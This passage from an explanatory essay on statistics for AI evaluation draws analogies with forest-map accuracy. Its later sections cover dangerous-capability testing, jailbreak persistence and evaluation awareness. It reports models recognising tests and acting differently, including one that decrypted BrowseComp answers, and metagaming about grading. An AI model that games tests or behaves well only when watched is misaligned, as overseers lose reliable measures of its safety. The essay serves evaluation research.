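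Estimates from different reference samples can also disagree. An earlier sample, also led by Senf, gave 38.2 million hectares for 2001–2018, over 40% more than the new one. In the conference abstract *All maps are wrong, but some are useful*, Senf, Wieland-Glasmann and colleagues (2026) propose combining several maps into one estimate, since relying on a single map can bias conclusions about change.

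*Europe's carbon sinks under pressure* (Lapac, 2026), written for the Technical University of Munich, describes a related study of biomass. The study found that Europe's forests lost 46% more biomass per hectare each year from 2018 on than in 1985–2017. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to drought and bark beetles, and call the growth in timber harvesting steady but moderate. Natural causes accounted for 17% of the losses in the earlier period and 23% in the later one. Together, these figures imply that losses from forest management also rose, by about 35%. Because the baseline covers 33 years, a steady rise in harvesting could produce this increase without a sudden jump.

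### Comparing two models on the same questions

Just as some map makers revisit the same sites, AI evaluators can give both models the same questions and compare the answers one question at a time. In an invented example, model A answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 83%.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| **A wrong** | 35 | 65 | 100 |
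| **Total** | 415 | 85 | 500 |

An evaluator who knows only the two totals has to treat the scores as independent and add their variances:

unpaired variance = (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 500 = 0.00060

The square root gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.8 to +7.8 points, so B's lead could easily be due to chance.

The paired calculation starts with the difference on each question, B's score minus A's. It is +1 on the 35 questions that only B got right, −1 on the 20 that only A got right, and 0 on the other 445. The average difference is 15/500, or 3 points, as before. The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Here the squares are 1 for 55 questions and 0 for the rest:

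paired variance = (55/500 − 0.03²) / 500 = 0.00022

The standard error is now 1.5 points, and the interval runs from about 0.1 to 5.9 points. It excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant only in the paired test. An evaluator using separate sets of questions would need about 1,380 questions per model to get the same precision.

Pairing helps because both models tend to find the same questions hard. If a random draw happens to include many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap between them hardly moves. Miller expresses this as a formula:

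paired variance = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If the two variances are equal, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' question scores halves the variance of the difference. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half. In the table above, the correlation is 0.64.

The result in the example is still borderline. The paired test gives a p-value of 0.04, meaning that two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. McNemar's test, another standard method for paired right-or-wrong answers, uses only the 55 questions on which the models differ and tests whether a 35 to 20 split could be chance. With the correction for small samples that *evalci* applies, it gives a p-value of about 0.06. At a threshold of 0.05, these two reasonable tests of the same data give opposite verdicts. It makes more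 sense to call the evidence for B moderate and, if the decision matters, to test the models on more questions.

Outsiders can do a paired test only if developers publish the result for each question. If they don't, Miller recommends that they publish the difference between the models, its paired standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. If the questions come in groups, the paired standard error needs the same correction for clustering as the standard error of a single score.

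### How many places on a leaderboard are real?

Leaderboards compare many models at once, which makes false differences more likely. Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, chance alone would make about two pairs seem different.

The July 2026 paper on *evalci*, the software library for confidence intervals, applies a correction for this to a published table of MMLU scores. The table covers nine models from 2024 or earlier, which scored between 69.4% and 89.9% on the 14,042 questions. The correction, Holm's method, sorts the p-values of all 36 pairwise comparisons from smallest to largest. It multiplies the smallest by 36, the next by 35 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match.

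Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after the correction.

| Higher model | Next model down | Gap (points) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |

Each of these gaps would pass a 5% test on its own under the ordinary unpaired formula. They fail only because the ranking involves so many comparisons. First place on the leaderboard is one of the doubtful positions.

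The count of three unconfirmed gaps out of eight is probably too high. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so the analysis had to treat their scores as independent. A paired test would have had narrower margins and might have confirmed some of the three gaps. A gap that fails the test could also be real but too small to detect with this number of questions.

The *evalci* paper mentions another weakness, which no significance test can fix. The source table does not show whether one team ran all nine models in the same way or copied some scores from the developers' own reports.

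### One model, two scores

The test setup can matter more than any of these error bars. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the perfect score.

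Mowshowitz also reports, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Claude therefore leads Astra by almost 9 points when both use that setup, but comparing their highest published scores would put Astra 21 points ahead. The confusion comes mostly from the setup, since changing it alone moved Astra's score by 30 points.

Neither of Astra's scores is wrong, because they measure different things. The standard setup measures what models can do under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with software that suits it. To compare the two models at their best, an evaluator would need a score for Claude on a setup adapted to Claude. As with the benchmark weights discussed earlier, the evaluator has to choose the estimand first and then use scores that all measure it.

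The same problem affects claims about progress. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. The rise from there to 100% reflects both better models and a better setup, just as the European forest figures reflected both logging and a more sensitive map. The rise to 70.3% with the standard setup is the fairer measure of how much the models improved, provided that setup stayed the same.

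### Trend lines when the tasks change

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, produces a widely cited trend line that has to remain valid when the tasks change. It measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR runs each model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

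Measuring difficulty in human time lets METR add harder tasks as models improve and still put every model on one scale. But two tasks that each take a person four hours may differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. If METR adds long tasks that happen to suit models, the strongest models' horizons will rise, while the horizons of weak models that fail all long tasks will hardly move. The trend will then steepen even though the models are the same.

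In January 2026, METR published a revised series, *Time Horizon 1.1*. It expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, moved the tests to different software and remeasured some older models. The time horizon had doubled about every 165 days since 2023 in the original series, and about every 131 days in the revised one. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 21 and the second by about 48. Both series show rapid exponential growth, so that conclusion does not depend on the choice of tasks, but a forecast that extends the trend by several years depends heavily on that choice.

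### Does running old models again solve the problem?

Measuring old and new models on the same tasks, with the same tools and scoring, removes the most obvious flaw in a trend line and allows a paired comparison. Similarly, Weisse and Potapov announced that the forest map's producers would run one improved algorithm on all the images since 2001. They expected this to remove inconsistencies caused by the algorithm but not those caused by the images, because a new algorithm can't supply images that earlier satellites didn't take.

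Older AI models have limits of this kind too. A setup designed for a new model may require skills that an older one lacks, such as using a certain tool or tracking a very long text, so the older model's low score partly reflects a poor fit with the setup. An invented example shows how much the answer can depend on the setup.

| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 40% | 50% |
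| **New model** | 60% | 80% |

A developer who publishes each model's score on the setup in use at the time will report a rise from 40% to 80%. The new model is 20 points better than the old one on the old setup and 30 points better on the new setup, so between a quarter and a half of the published rise comes from the change in setup. Rerunning only the old model, on the new setup, would show the 30-point advantage but not that its size depends on the tools. Showing that dependence requires scores for both models on both setups. The 40-point rise is still the right number for someone who wants to know how much the best available systems improved, tools included.

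If every old model scores zero on a set of very hard new tasks, rerunning those models shows only that they were worse than the new one, not by how much or how fast they had been improving. Keeping a set of medium-difficulty tasks that both old and new models sometimes solve makes it possible to measure the difference.

An evaluator can limit the repeat runs to a few hundred randomly chosen tasks, because pairing makes a small sample fairly precise. If only the scoring has changed, the evaluator does not need to rerun the old models, provided that someone saved their answers and can grade them again under the new rules.

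Old models can be rerun only if they are still available. Senf and colleagues could apply their 2026 rules to images from 1985 because the Landsat archive had kept the images. When a company withdraws a model, outsiders may be left with only the model's published scores. Evaluators who plan to change a test should therefore run both the old and new versions on any model they expect to lose access to, while they still can, and save every answer.

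## Do these methods fit tests for dangerous capabilities?

Map accuracy is an average over every pixel, but the danger of an AI model depends on the most that a skilled and persistent user could get out of it. Sampling theory helps little with estimating that maximum. It is more useful afterward, when a company has to choose safeguards based on limited results.

### How companies test for dangerous capabilities

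Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that names the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take when a model reaches them. Testing starts from a threat scenario, an account of who might do what harm and where a model could help. For Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, Google DeepMind drew its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It called its estimates of the resulting harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

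Evaluators then choose tasks that resemble the difficult steps of a scenario. The cybersecurity benchmark SRE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. For biology, evaluators may ask a model questions about laboratory work, or run a trial in which people try to do the work with a model's help.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a task it could do, so evaluators often elicit its abilities by testing a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports using a variant of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI's highest cybersecurity scores for GPT-6 Astra also come from a version without the safeguards that customers encounter.

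Experts interpret the results, and the company decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision, according to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a user-written summary of the company's system cards.

In September 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). It argued that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and shared several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

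OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its risk scale for cybersecurity. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. By the release on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it strengthened the model's safeguards.

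Neither decision came from comparing one score with one cutoff. Anthropic's summary describes a small drop in Opus 5.5's election-integrity score as within the margin of error, but it justifies the biology decision by citing the kinds of mistakes the model makes. The cybersecurity scores noze lists for Astra are percentages without margins of error, although for SRE-Bench it gives results for both one attempt and four attempts. *Section 2*, an outside summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that the company's policy since February 2026 has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

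### A small chance, tried many times

Suppose a model gives real help with a harmful task in 1% of attempts. A user who makes 200 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, of at least one success. Although a map that is wrong at only 1% of its pixels is excellent, a model that gives dangerous help 1% of the time may be almost as useful to a patient attacker as one that always does.

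The attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is often easy in a computer attack, because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. Someone with 200 different sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them correct, might need years to find out which one. The 87% is therefore a better guide to the danger in cybersecurity than in biology.

It also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which real results contradict. The table uses the SRE-Bench scores from noze. The middle column shows the score four attempts would give if all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent.

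| Model | Solved on first attempt | Expected within four attempts | Actually solved within four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 96.2% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | almost 100% | 99.2% |

Sol falls far short of the prediction, probably because it solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Repeating an attempt helps only with the tasks in between. An evaluator who wants to know what a user could achieve in 200 attempts can't calculate it from the average success rate, and should make many attempts at each task.

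The same problem arises with prompts. Imagine two models that get the same score on a random sample of prompts, each giving harmful help 1% of the time. The first has a 1% chance of doing so whatever the prompt. The second always helps with one prompt in a hundred and never with the rest. Anyone who learns a working prompt for the second model can get harmful help every time they use it, and can publish it for others.

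Attackers don't choose prompts at random, either. A random guess opens a lock with five dials of ten digits each one time in 100,000. An evaluator who tried 1,000 random combinations would probably never see it open, and the rule of three would then correctly put the success rate of random guesses below 0.3%. But that rate doesn't apply to a thief who can hear each dial click at the right digit, and who therefore needs at most 50 tries. A model's partial answers and refusals can guide an attacker in much the same way.

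Jones and colleagues' forecasting method looks at the riskiest queries instead of the average one, but it doesn't account for adaptive attackers either.

### What better elicitation would have found

A test for a dangerous capability sets a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing the task shows that the model is capable of it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different prompts, different tools or more attempts. Poor elicitation therefore always biases results towards making the model look less capable, and a larger sample does not remove this bias.

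A test's standard setup can greatly understate what a model can do. On ARC-AGI-3, an adapted setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 70.3% to 100%. If that had been a test for a dangerous capability with a threshold of 80%, a model capable of a perfect score would have fallen below the threshold under the standard setup. Testing it on ten times as many tasks would only have narrowed the interval around 70.3%. On SRE-Bench, allowing three more attempts raised Sol's score by almost 13 points. Neither improvement required training a new model. The gain varies greatly between models and tasks, so an evaluator cannot add the gain measured on one test to the score on another.

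Evaluators can at least show how hard they tried. Suppose a team improves its prompts and tools over five rounds, and the scores are 20%, 31%, 38%, 40% and 41%. The gains are shrinking, which is some evidence that more work of the same kind would add little. If the scores were instead 20%, 27%, 35%, 44% and 52%, the team stopped too early. Even the first pattern proves little about methods nobody on the team thought of.

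Another precaution is to act before the test shows a dangerous level. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "Tracked Capability Levels" to its framework. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment, and precautions in proportion to the risk, before a model reaches the more serious "Critical Capability Levels". The gap between the two levels allows for what the tests missed. How large the gap should be is a matter of judgement, since no sampling formula covers it.

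### Saying exactly what the test measures

Map makers define an estimand before collecting data, and this practice also suits tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies usually define their thresholds by what a model can do. Under one of two definitions, OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can do this "with the right tools and access".

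This is a sensible description of the danger, but two careful evaluators could still test for it in different ways. They would have to decide which systems count as hardened, how many are "many", which tools the model gets and how much it may spend on each target. One possible estimand is the share of systems on a declared list that the model breaks into at least once in 20 attempts, with its safeguards removed and a budget of $10,000 per system. That is a proportion over a finite population, so an evaluator can estimate it from a random sample of the list. Because one break-in in 20 attempts counts as success, the average over systems still describes the model's best result on each one.

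The definition of the estimand should also specify the version of the system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A test without safeguards measures what a user could do after getting around them or stealing the model. A test of Fable as sold measures the model and its safeguards together. A low score on the second test is evidence that the safeguards work, but it reveals little about the underlying model.

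### Choosing a cutoff by the cost of mistakes

With any threshold, the company can miss a dangerous model (omission) or restrict a harmless one (commission). Map makers sometimes put more weight on avoiding one kind of error, depending on how the map will be used. Officers sent to stop illegal logging need a map with few false detections. To divide a region into strata before sampling, Tyukavina and colleagues prefer a map with few omissions, even if it has many false detections. In that case, a false detection only requires an extra check, while a single omission can dominate the estimate, as in the Colombian Amazon.

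A first round of tests for dangerous capabilities resembles the second case. A false alarm leads to further tests, but a model that passes may not be examined more closely. A false alarm does more harm in the final decision on whether to keep a model from the public, because researchers and defenders could lose a useful tool. A company could therefore reasonably use a low cutoff for the first round and a higher one for the last.

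Suppose a company has a pool of several thousand hacking tasks. Its experts decide that a model is dangerous if it can solve at least 20% of the pool, given ten attempts at each task. Evaluators test a model on 40 tasks drawn at random, and it solves 6, or 15%.

The score is below the threshold, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 30%. If the evaluators thought every success rate equally likely before the test, Bayes' rule now gives a 26% chance that the model's true rate is 20% or more.

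Whether 26% is acceptable depends on the costs. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 20 times as much harm as putting unneeded safeguards on a harmless one. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost is 20q without safeguards and 1 − q with them. The two are equal when q is 1/21, or 4.8%. In general:

add safeguards if q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

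At 26%, the company should clearly add them. The next table applies the rule to every possible result for three cost ratios. The last two columns show how often each cutoff would misclassify a model that can really solve 25% of the pool and one that can really solve 10%.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Add safeguards if the model solves at least | Model at 25% escapes safeguards | Model at 10% gets them needlessly |
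|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 18% | 4% |
| 5 | 6 of 40 | 4% | 21% |
| 20 | 4 of 40 | 0.5% | 58% |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 8 out of 40, which matches the 20% threshold. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to 4 out of 40, and more than half of the models with a true rate of 10% get safeguards they don't need.

More tasks would reduce both kinds of error. Let t be the danger threshold and p the true rate of a safer model. The approximate number of tasks needed is:

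n = [(1.645 × √(t(1 − t)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (t − p)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the safer model an 80% chance of being cleared. With a threshold of 20%, a model at 10% needs about 83 tasks. A model at 15% needs about 370, because it is much harder to distinguish from a model at the threshold. Evaluators can do this calculation before they build the test. If they can run only 40 tasks, they will know that a model just under the threshold will probably not pass.

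Elicitation can matter more than any of this. Suppose the experts believe that determined attackers would solve 1.5 times as many tasks as the evaluators did. A model that solves 13.3% of the tasks in the test would then solve 20% for attackers, which is the dangerous level. The chance that the model with 6 successes is dangerous rises from 26% to 70%, and at a cost ratio of 20 the cutoff drops from 4 tasks to 2. The factor of 1.5 is a guess, but leaving it out means assuming that attackers will do no better than the evaluators.

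Companies already make this kind of trade-off, though not necessarily with numbers. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) while it worked on reducing false alarms from its filters. In effect, it accepted more false alarms, or commission errors, to avoid missing jailbreaks, or omission errors. It also lets organisations with a good reason apply for Mythos, the version of its top model with fewer restrictions. This reduces the harm from false alarms, which makes a cautious cutoff easier to justify.

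### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some threats depend on what people can do with a model's help, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but 76 people had no access to AI, while the other 77 could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

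The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. They had five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a common laboratory virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

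| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | (p = 0.059) |
| Success at a typical task (pooled model) | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main question, but the difference was not statistically significant. It did better on four of the five separate tasks, though no difference was significant among all participants. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

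The last row comes from a Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing how few people had finished. It combines evidence from all five tasks and gives an 86% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. A few people who got far can therefore account for a lead at many steps.

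### What "no significant difference" supports

The trial does not show that the models were useless to novices. An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, a ratio of 2.1, which is within the interval.

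Low completion rates caused the problem. With only nine successes in total, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times the actual group size.

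The result is more informative in percentage points. The difference between the groups was −1.4 points, with a rough 95% interval from −9 to +6, so the trial is good evidence against the 22-point gain its planners had assumed. A company worried that AI would let most novices complete this work in eight weeks could take some comfort from the trial, but not a company worried about a smaller increase, because going from 6% to 12% of a large population could mean many more people with a dangerous skill.

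Random assignment protects the comparison between the groups in the same way that random selection protects a map sample. But the participants were volunteers, not a random sample of the people who might misuse a model, and the trial measured their average result. They also had only four hours of training in using AI. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A more practised user might have got more out of the same models, so the elicitation gap affects human trials too.

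Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. They also did separate tasks, not one continuous project. The completion rates therefore don't estimate how many novices could carry out a real attack.

The result also describes models from the summer of 2025. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic treats as able to help with known weapons, came out more than a year later. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", and mention that newer biology tools make fewer of the errors that hindered their participants. In the trial, models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. A later model that avoided those mistakes could help novices much more, even if it were otherwise no better.

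Good scores on biology benchmarks did not guarantee that the models would be much help to beginners in a laboratory, and this is the finding most likely to last. A new trial would be needed to test whether that gap remains for current models. Since a trial takes months and new models appear faster than that, companies will often have to decide without one.

### Where judgement does better than counting

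Some tests for dangerous capabilities have too few tasks to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model solves 3 of 10 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Writing more tasks may be impossible when only a few people know the subject, or unwise when the tasks describe dangerous work.

An expert can learn much more from reading the model's ten attempts than from the score. One failure may come from a mistyped file name that any user would correct, another from a basic misunderstanding that makes all later steps useless. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters most when a harmful project needs every step to work. Suppose a project has five steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the project about 33% of the time, if the steps are independent. A model that always gets four steps right and never the fifth has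 the same average but never finishes. Anthropic's argument from "disqualifying" weaknesses relies on a missing step like this. It holds only as long as the user can't get help with that step elsewhere, which an expert would also have to judge.

Expert judgement is also quick. Tyukavina and colleagues explain that speed can matter more than exact location in satellite alerts about illegal logging, because the loggers may be gone within days. Similarly, OpenAI published its August warning about Astra the day after it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical capability, and the firmer finding came later.

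But experts can be badly wrong. In a study that accompanied the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed and, probably, how much AI would help. The people planning the trial underestimated how many beginners could grow cells. They had expected this to be difficult, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

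Those errors would have led to too much caution about the models of 2025, but experts could also miss a sudden improvement. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

Companies could make expert judgement easier to check by adopting some of the rules that map makers apply to interpreters. Several experts could independently read the same attempts, without knowing which model produced them, and each write down a probability that the model crosses the threshold before any discussion begins. The company could mix in attempts by older models whose abilities are better known, to see whether the experts can tell the difference. The recorded probabilities could also be used in the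 cost rule above. If five experts gave 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 40%, a decision-maker would learn more from that range than from an announcement that the experts had found the model below the threshold.

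## What if the model has seen the test or knows it is being tested?

Checking a map does not change it, but AI evaluators can lose this advantage in two ways. A model may have seen the test questions or their answers during training (contamination). It may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. In both cases, the tasks in the sample differ from the tasks outside it, even if the evaluator chose them at random.

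### Shared places and shared answers

Tyukavina and colleagues let assessors check a map in the places where its maker trained the algorithm, because those places are part of the map. The reference labels there must come from independent work.

Suppose a map is right at 95% of its training places and at 80% of all other places, and the training places make up 1% of the map. Its true accuracy is 80.15%. A random sample will also consist of about 1% training places, so its estimate of accuracy is right on average.

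Now suppose an AI model answers 95% of the questions it saw in training and 80% of new ones, and it has seen 30% of a benchmark. It scores 84.5%. If it has seen only 1% of the tasks that people will bring to it, its accuracy for them is 80.15%, and the score is more than 4 points too high. Let s be the share of seen items in the test and t their share in the target population. If b is the accuracy on seen items and a the accuracy on new ones, then:

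overstatement = (s − t) × (b − a)

Random sampling from a map makes s equal to t on average. Publishing a benchmark makes s larger than t, because a model may then train on those questions but not on the many similar ones that nobody has written down.

When a benchmark leaks into a model's training data, the answers often come with the questions, which is like training a map on the reference labels used to check its accuracy. Tyukavina and colleagues say that standard reference datasets shared by many map makers would need clear restrictions against training on them. Developers of language models would find such a restriction harder to follow, because they collect text from much of the web and may include a benchmark by accident.

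Bean and colleagues found that at least 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. This reuse makes it more likely that the questions were already in the training data.

A model with web access can even find the answers during the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information online, and its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and public code discussions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. Contamination and evaluation awareness occurred together in these cases, because the model could look for the key only after it had recognised the test.

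### Comparing old questions with fresh ones

An evaluator can look for contamination by writing new questions and comparing the model's scores on the old and new ones. In the example above, the model would score 84.5% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones. With 500 questions of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about −0.2 to 9.2 points. That interval includes zero, so an evaluator could easily miss the contamination with a test of this size.

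Scores may also drop because the new questions are harder. Evaluators could rule this out by writing one pool of questions, publishing a random half and keeping the rest secret. The two halves would start out equally hard, apart from chance differences. If models later did better on the published half, publication would be the likely cause.

### Sealed tests

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that NIST keeps private (NIST, 2026). Data providers supply an original dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST plans to publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty.

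The programme began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests. The first three cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. Models must analyse images in all three, according to NIST's announcement of the programme.

Sealing the data protects against contamination but does not make the tasks representative. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests. It warns against expecting a model's results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks.

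Repeated use can weaken a sealed test even if no question leaks. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, to a sealed test of 400 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2 points. If the random errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 83.7% on average, and a developer who reports only that score will overstate the model's accuracy by nearly 4 points.

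An evaluator can solve this by drawing fresh tasks at random from a large sealed pool. A pool of 10,000 tasks would allow 25 rounds of 400 tasks each, with the tasks retired after each round. The tasks that remain are always a random subset of the original pool, so every round gives an unbiased estimate for the whole pool. The developer's best version would score about 80% on average in the next round.

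Models tested in different rounds answer different questions, so comparing them is less precise than a paired comparison. An evaluator can avoid this by testing them in the same round. A bigger risk is that testing may leak the questions. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question and could store it. The evaluator then needs a contract that forbids storing the questions, or a copy of the model to run in a closed environment.

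### Models can usually recognise a test

A model can recognise a test even when the test has been kept secret. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in three ways for the company's GPT-5.2 model. They first gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They then used AI monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for "metagaming", or reasoning about how people oversee and grade the model.

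| Source of transcripts | Detector says "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Private question-answering test | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

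The last two tests were never public, yet the detector recognised almost every transcript. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

The first column measures how well the model identifies tests when asked, not whether the possibility comes up in its reasoning as it works. In real use, a conversation the model flagged as a test could also easily be real. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, a detector with these error rates would flag nearly all the tests but also about 5% of the real conversations, so only about 2% of the flagged conversations would be tests.

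*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different way to measure awareness, which Anthropic used in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

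In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, one of its smaller models, Anthropic also reports that the model states its awareness of tests significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the companies used different scenarios and looked for different signs.

cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, in either direction or size. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and awareness influenced the model's choices in another 43%, where it behaved well. If nobody knows what the model would otherwise have done in those cases, its rate of misbehaviour without awareness could be anywhere from 1% to 44%. The top of that range is implausible, but narrowing it requires an estimate of the effect.

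### Does awareness change behaviour?

When a developer calls a new model "safer than its predecessor", the claim means that the model scored better on a set of tests, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges. That comparison can mislead if the new model is just better at recognising tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

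Researchers can study the effect of test awareness by trying to reduce it. A talk on FAR.AI's website, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes such an experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. Researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that had become stronger during alignment training, many of them linked to fake or suspicious content. With some of these patterns suppressed, the model mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made it look safer than it was. The evidence is imperfect because some of the patterns also concerned fiction and machine-written text, so suppressing them may have changed more than the model's test awareness.

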